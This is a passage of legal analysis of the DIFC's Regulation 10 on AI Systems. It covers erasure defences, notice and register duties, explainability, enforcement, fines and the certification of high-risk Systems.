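Article 30 has no equivalent of the rights-restriction statement, and both defences apply only if the controller collected the data from the person. This is a serious limit for AI, because developers get much of their training data from websites, data brokers and business customers.

A developer that is subject to the law and trains a model on public web pages may not have to inform each person individually, because doing so could take disproportionate effort. But if someone in the data has a valid ground for erasure, the developer cannot refuse merely because removal is technically infeasible. On paper, a person whose data the developer scraped has a stronger right to erasure than a client who read and acknowledged a warning.

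Vendors face a similar problem. If a vendor uses a bank's client chats to improve its own general product, it probably decides the purpose itself and acts as a controller. Because the vendor got the chats from the bank, it cannot rely on a statement that covers data it collected directly from clients. The bank's warning would not obviously help the vendor, even if it described the training accurately.

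Rectification is less certain, but a developer probably has to meet the conditions in Article 33(4) before relying on technical infeasibility. It cannot meet them for data from elsewhere. Article 33(1)(c) gives a right to correction "unless it is not technically feasible", which a developer might treat as a complete defence that needs no statement. However, the provision is "subject to" Article 33(4), whose conditions would have no purpose for rectification if infeasibility were always enough.

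The Regulation 10 notice requirements are the same regardless of where the data came from. The notice must indicate the effect on rights even if a System uses only credit bureau records, so it provides information that Article 30 left out, but it does not provide the defence.

### Does the statement protect people?

The DIFC thinks the notice extends the existing transparency rights. In its 2024 award application, it wrote that Regulation 10 "activates a key protection" in Article 29(1)(h)(ix). It reasoned that people should be able to understand how firms process their data and, as far as possible, control it, and that they should at least know if advanced technology prevents them from exercising their rights.

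Under Article 29 alone, a firm could deploy a System without the warning by saying that it was not "necessary" in the circumstances. Regulation 10 removes that option. A good argument for this change is that people who learn about the restriction in advance can keep sensitive details out of a chat or choose another provider. Regulation 10 also did not create the defence, which dates from 2020.

The objection is that disclosure can replace the right itself. A client who acknowledges the warning may be unable to have an error corrected years later, when the error starts to matter. The law also does not require the firm to offer an alternative to people who will not accept the restriction. Article 39 prohibits firms from denying services to people who exercise their rights, but a person who declines to acknowledge a warning has arguably not exercised one. Regulation 10 already requires firms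 to disclose the restriction, so they can obtain the defence with little extra effort.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller may refuse erasure for specific reasons, such as a legal obligation to keep the data. Unlike under DIFC law, having warned people in advance that erasure would be technically infeasible is not one of those reasons. A DIFC bank that is also subject to the GDPR therefore cannot rely on such a warning to refuse an erasure request made under the GDPR.

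The wording of the law supports the objection more than the other position. The test under Article 33(4) is whether erasure is feasible, not whether the firm could reasonably have designed a System that allowed it. A firm that never considered erasure can therefore have a better defence than one that built a partial means of deletion. This fits poorly with the DIFC Authority's aim in 2023 of ensuring that negative impacts on people's rights "are minimised or eliminated".

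Other duties reduce the problem. Firms must still apply privacy by design, and technology that makes rights harder to exercise may count as high-risk processing, which has stricter rules. The Commissioner could use these duties against a firm whose restriction was avoidable. A better solution would be to amend Article 33(4) so that the defence is available only if the firm had no reasonable alternative design. The 2026 proposals, as Hadef & Partners describe them, would change the regulations but not the law, so they would leave the defence as it is.

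## What can people demand beyond the notice, and who enforces it?

Beyond the notice, people can ask for evidence of how a firm controls its System and for a register of what the System does with personal data. These duties are in paragraphs (c) to (h) of Regulation 10.2.2. The table summarises them from AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), an unofficial copy of the text in an archive of AI laws.

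| Paragraph | What the firm must produce | Who can ask | Can the firm redact it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c) | Evidence that the System meets any audit or certification requirements that apply to it | "Any affected party" | Yes |
| (d) | Evidence of algorithms that make the System seek human intervention when processing may be unfair or discriminatory, and an assessment of the risk of unjust bias or high-risk processing | "Any affected party" | Yes |
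| (e) | The same kind of evidence for access by the police and other authorities, with a risk assessment | "Any relevant party" | Yes |
| (f) | The same kind of evidence for breaches of Regulation 9, which covers marketing and cookies, with a risk assessment | "Any relevant party" | Yes |
| (g) | The register | "Any relevant party" | No |
| (h) | Any other information that shows compliance | The Commissioner | No |

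Like the duty to give notice, these duties fall on "a Deployer or an Operator". Regulation 10 sets no deadline for a reply. It also doesn't require the notice to mention that people can make these requests, so a client could read a compliant notice and not learn that the register exists. A firm could fix this by linking to the register from the notice.

### Evidence of human intervention

Suppose a bank's scoring System refers an application to a loan officer whenever the result depends heavily on the applicant's address, which can be a proxy for nationality. If a refused applicant asks for evidence under paragraph (d), the bank could describe this rule and supply test results showing that it works. The bank need not hand over source code, but merely stating that safeguards exist would not count as evidence.

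The drafting leaves some doubt about whether a System must have such algorithms. Paragraph (d) refers to "any algorithm(s)", so a bank with none might reply that it has nothing to show. Paragraphs (e) and (f) refer to "an algorithm or algorithms", which implies there must be at least one. It would be odd for the DIFC to require a safeguard against unlawful marketing but not one against discrimination. Mayer Brown think firms must be able to produce evidence of all three. That is the safer reading, especially because Regulation 10.3.1 requires designers to avoid bias or, where possible, mitigate it.

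Paragraph (e) applies when an authority must have access to personal data to prevent or prosecute crime. The System has to involve a person then, so an AI agent should not release a client's records by itself. Anyone who asks is entitled to evidence of this mechanism but not to information about a particular police request, so the bank can answer without tipping off a suspect.

The risk assessments may be more useful to most people than the algorithms. Under paragraph (d), an applicant can ask whether the bank considered unjust bias and what it concluded. Paragraph (f) instead refers to "conducting" an assessment, so a firm could argue that it must carry out the assessment but need not share it. Nothing suggests that the DIFC intended this difference in wording.

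### Who can ask, and what firms can withhold

Regulation 10 does not define "affected party" or "relevant party". A person refused a loan is clearly an affected party. A company refused one because of its directors' records probably is too, since the drafters wrote "party" rather than "Data Subject".

"Relevant party" may be wider. It could include an auditor, or a bank that wants evidence from its vendor. It might also include a consumer group or a journalist, though a firm would surely dispute that. The choice of terms has no obvious logic, because paragraph (e) uses "relevant" even though a person whose records the police obtain is as affected as anyone. The simplest policy for a firm is to answer anyone whose data the System has processed, whichever paragraph they cite.

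For paragraphs (c) to (f), the firm can redact or summarise its evidence, but only as far as necessary to protect its intellectual property or comply with legal restrictions. A bank could remove the exact threshold that sends a case to a loan officer if that threshold were a trade secret, but it could not remove a test result just because it was embarrassing. The firm first decides what to redact or summarise. If the Commissioner asks, it must hand over the full version and make any changes to the redactions that the Commissioner requires.

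### The register

Waystone compare the register to the record of processing activities that firms already keep under the Data Protection Law. The difference is that outsiders can ask to see it. It must list:

- the System's use cases, and why the processing is necessary and proportionate;
- how data subjects can get access to information in the System;
- whether the firm will use the System "solely to make automated decisions";
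- the third parties and public authorities that process the data under stable arrangements, or on one of the law's lawful bases;
- the contractual obligations of joint controllers, processors and sub-processors;
- where the other parties are, and the safeguards for sending data there.

The entry on automated decisions matters most to a refused applicant, who can demand a manual review only if the decision was solely automated. But the drafters misplaced "solely", applying it to what the System is used for rather than how it makes decisions. If a System rejects applicants without human involvement but also answers their questions, it is not used solely to make decisions, so the bank could truthfully answer "no" and still mislead the applicant. The bank should instead state which decisions the System makes without human involvement.

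The entry on contracts is the most sensitive for businesses, because the redaction rule doesn't extend to the register. So a vendor may be able to withhold part of an algorithm but not its data protection obligations to the bank. This should be tolerable in practice, because a register that lists the obligations, such as deleting client data after 90 days, doesn't have to reproduce the contract or its prices.

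### Explaining a decision

Regulation 10.3.1(c) requires a System's processing to be "explainable". The firm must be able to describe it in plain language to data subjects and "other stakeholders", and support the description with appropriate evidence. Regulation 10.3.2 bans the use of Systems that don't meet this design requirement. The requirement does not expressly give a refused loan applicant the right to an individual explanation. But if the applicant asks why the loan was refused and the bank has no answer, the bank will struggle to show that the System's processing is explainable.

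This duty fills part of a gap in the older law, under which people learn about the logic of automated decisions before any decision exists. The requirement for evidence is important with chatbots because a language model can generate a plausible reason for almost any suggestion, whether or not that reason influenced the result. The firm should therefore check the explanation against what the System did.

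Neither "explainable" nor "appropriate" has a definition. Where the Commissioner has issued no guidance, the DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions* refer readers to the UK Information Commissioner's Office, because the DIFC modelled its law largely on the UK's. UK guidance may help with explanations generally, although the UK's data protection law has no direct equivalent of Regulation 10.

### Complaints to the Commissioner

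Regulation 10.3.5 lets data subjects submit a complaint "challenging the outcome" of a System's processing, in accordance with Parts 9 and 10 of the Data Protection Law. Part 9 covers remedies, but Part 10 contains only general exemptions, so the reference to Part 10 is either a mistake or a reminder that exemptions may defeat a complaint.

The Commissioner is unlikely to reverse a refused loan, although the word "outcome" could be read to let an applicant ask for that. The Commissioner investigates contraventions of the law, so an applicant who merely thinks the bank was too cautious would probably fail. An applicant who shows that the score relied on a false record of default, or that the bank refused a manual review it owed, would have a much better case. Even then, the natural remedy is a corrected record and a new decision rather than an order to lend.

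The Commissioner may decline to investigate if the person has not tried a better way of resolving the matter, so it makes sense to complain to the firm first. According to the DIFC's FAQ, the Commissioner's office closes most investigations within six months. It prefers to settle disputes, and most settlements involve an apology, a release of information or something similar. Anyone who disagrees with a finding or direction has 30 days to appeal to the DIFC Courts.

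The FAQ describes the Commissioner's office as independent of the DIFC's governing bodies when it decides whether to investigate. A complaint about one of the DIFC Authority's own Systems would test that independence, because the Commissioner is also the Authority's Chief Legal Officer.

### Directions and fines

The Commissioner can investigate misleading notices as unfair or deceptive practices and, according to Baker Botts, can do the same with false claims of compliance with the law. The Commissioner can also impose fines and issue directions, such as one requiring a bank to correct its notice.

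Schedule 2 of the law lists administrative fines. The DIFC changed three of the maximum amounts on 15 July 2025, according to Kennedys and Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates*:

| Breach | Previous maximum | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to complete the annual assessment by a mandatory data protection officer | No specific fine | USD 25,000 |
| Failing to carry out an impact assessment before high-risk processing | USD 20,000 | USD 50,000 |
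| Breaching the rules on sharing data with public authorities | USD 10,000 | USD 50,000 |

None of these is a fine for a missing notice. Noqta's *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026), an article by a technology consultancy, gives a range of roughly USD 25,000 to USD 50,000 per violation, but it wrongly presents the maximum fines for particular breaches as a general scale. For a missing or false Regulation 10 notice, the greater risk is probably the general fine under Article 62, which has no fixed maximum and depends on the seriousness of the breach and the risk of harm.

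The Commissioner has so far dealt mostly with routine matters. DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* reports 331 inspections in 2024 but only three investigations, all then pending. The office issued 64 decision notices imposing administrative fines that year, down from 173 in 2023, for breaches such as failing to renew a registration or answer an investigator. It inspects firms through an automated questionnaire. The factors DIFC lists for choosing them include their size, business and previous fines, but not their use of AI.

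### Suing for compensation

Since 15 July 2025, Article 64A has let data subjects claim compensation in the DIFC Courts for damage caused by a breach of the law or the regulations, which include Regulation 10. Kennedys explain that the damage can be financial or non-financial. Distress is enough, even without medical evidence of psychiatric injury.

People could already apply to the court for compensation under Article 64, according to the DIFC's FAQ, but Kennedys think the 2025 change goes much further. They expect claims to increase gradually and more people to request their data before suing. Requests for the register and the risk assessments would serve the same purpose.

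Proving that a missing notice caused damage will be difficult. If a bank fails to tell an applicant about its scoring System and then refuses the loan, the refusal caused the loss and the missing notice may have made no difference. A client would have a stronger claim if they typed details of an illness into a chatbot, later learned that the firm could not remove those details from its model, and would not have shared them if warned.

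The claimant can sue the controller, the processor or both. Either has a defence if it proves that it was "in no way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. I doubt that a bank would often succeed by arguing that its vendor never explained how the System worked, since the bank chose to use the System with clients without the information it needed.

### When did enforcement begin?

Regulation 10 has been binding since 1 September 2023. Its text gives no later date for enforcement, but several advisers do. Waystone wrote before 2026 that the DIFC planned to start enforcing the regulation in early 2026. Malik (2026), in *DIFC Regulation 10*, a blog post for the compliance software company Vanta, says full enforcement began in January 2026. Noqta gives the date as 1 January 2026 and calls it the end of a transition period.

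None of them quotes the Commissioner, who appears to have made no public statement confirming the date. Mayer Brown's article of 19 January 2026 doesn't mention that enforcement had just begun. Most likely, the Commissioner's office told firms informally when it would start checking compliance. That would not excuse earlier breaches, and it would not obviously prevent a client from suing over a notice that was missing in, say, August 2025.

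There also appears to be no published Regulation 10 case. The DIFC's enforcement page lists four decision notices from investigations between 2022 and 2025 by number, without giving their subjects. Malik and Noqta say enforcement is under way but name no firm the Commissioner has penalised. In December 2024, Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties* described investigations as rare but increasing, and suggested that autonomous systems might attract more scrutiny.

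### Can a notice make a System high-risk?

Regulation 10.3.3 restricts Systems that carry out the type of high-risk processing in sub-clause (a) of the law's definition. Malik paraphrases this type as new or different technology that materially increases the risks to people's security or rights, or makes those rights harder to exercise. The definition has three other categories, including automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions. The text of Regulation 10.3.3 refers only to the first category, although Malik implies that any of the four can trigger the restrictions. Under that text, a credit-scoring System is not covered merely because it makes important decisions.

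The first category closely resembles what the notice must disclose. If a bank tells clients that it cannot remove what its new chatbot has learned from their conversations, it has admitted in writing that the technology makes erasure harder. That is one of the two ways to meet the category's definition.

The definition covers "different" technology as well as new technology, and a chatbot is different from whatever the bank used before, so the bank would have a weak argument if it replied that chatbots are no longer new. It has a better argument if the same restriction existed under its old system, because then the chatbot would not have made anything harder. A notice stating that the System has no effect on rights is not an admission, although the System may still be high-risk for other reasons.

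The notice is only evidence of the System's status. Deleting the admission would leave the System just as risky and make the notice misleading. But the consequences give firms a motive to understate the problem. High-risk processing requires an impact assessment and a data protection officer, with the fines described above for failing to complete the assessments. Regulation 10.3.3 then adds four conditions:

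- the Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for high-risk Systems;
- the System complies with them;
- the System processes personal data only for purposes that people have defined or approved;
- the Deployer or Operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer.

All the conditions must be met, because the word "and" links them. Mayer Brown's summary uses "or" and leaves out the second condition. On that reading, a bank could run an uncertified high-risk System just by appointing an officer, which would make the other conditions pointless.

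A rights-restriction statement may therefore excuse a bank from erasing data while requiring it to have the System certified. That reduces the advantage of building a System that cannot erase data. An applicant can also use paragraph (d) to ask for the bank's assessment of high-risk processing and compare it with the notice.

### Certification and the Autonomous Systems Officer

Reports about certification seem to conflict. According to Waystone's *Regulatory Update* (2024), the Commissioner published an accreditation and certification framework in September 2024. But Mayer Brown wrote in January 2026 that certification requirements were still to come.

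Separating the two types of certification resolves most of the conflict. The 2024 framework is for high-risk Systems and covers first how an organisation becomes an accredited certification body, then how that body certifies a System. Mayer Brown expected general requirements for all Systems in 2026, and further guidance on high-risk ones. Firms couldn't get certificates as soon as the framework was published, because a certification body had to be accredited first. In a later guide, Waystone still told firms to prepare for when such bodies existed.

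By September 2026, Malik was describing Vanta's partner, Middle East Privacy, as an accredited body. Middle East Privacy also supplies outsourced Autonomous Systems Officers. If it certified a System for a client whose officer it also supplied, the certificate would be much less convincing as evidence under paragraph (c). For an ordinary System with no applicable requirements, people currently have nothing to see under that paragraph.

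The Autonomous Systems Officer must have broadly the same competencies, status and tasks as a data protection officer. Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024) describes an advisory committee of outside experts that would help write the job description. The role was still unsettled in June 2026, when the DIFC's consultation proposed to define it. Hadef & Partners explain that the officer would need extra technical and governance expertise, so a firm's data protection officer may not qualify. Firms that need no such officer would still have to make someone responsible for oversight. Neither the current text nor the proposals, as Hadef & Partners describe them, would require the notice to name that person, though a name would give clients somewhere to send their requests.

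The consultation also proposed a new Regulation 11, under which the Commissioner could recognise outside accreditation and certification frameworks. A System with a recognised certificate might avoid a separate DIFC process. This would save firms money, but a client who asked for evidence could receive a foreign certificate that covers the System's security but not whether people can understand its notice.
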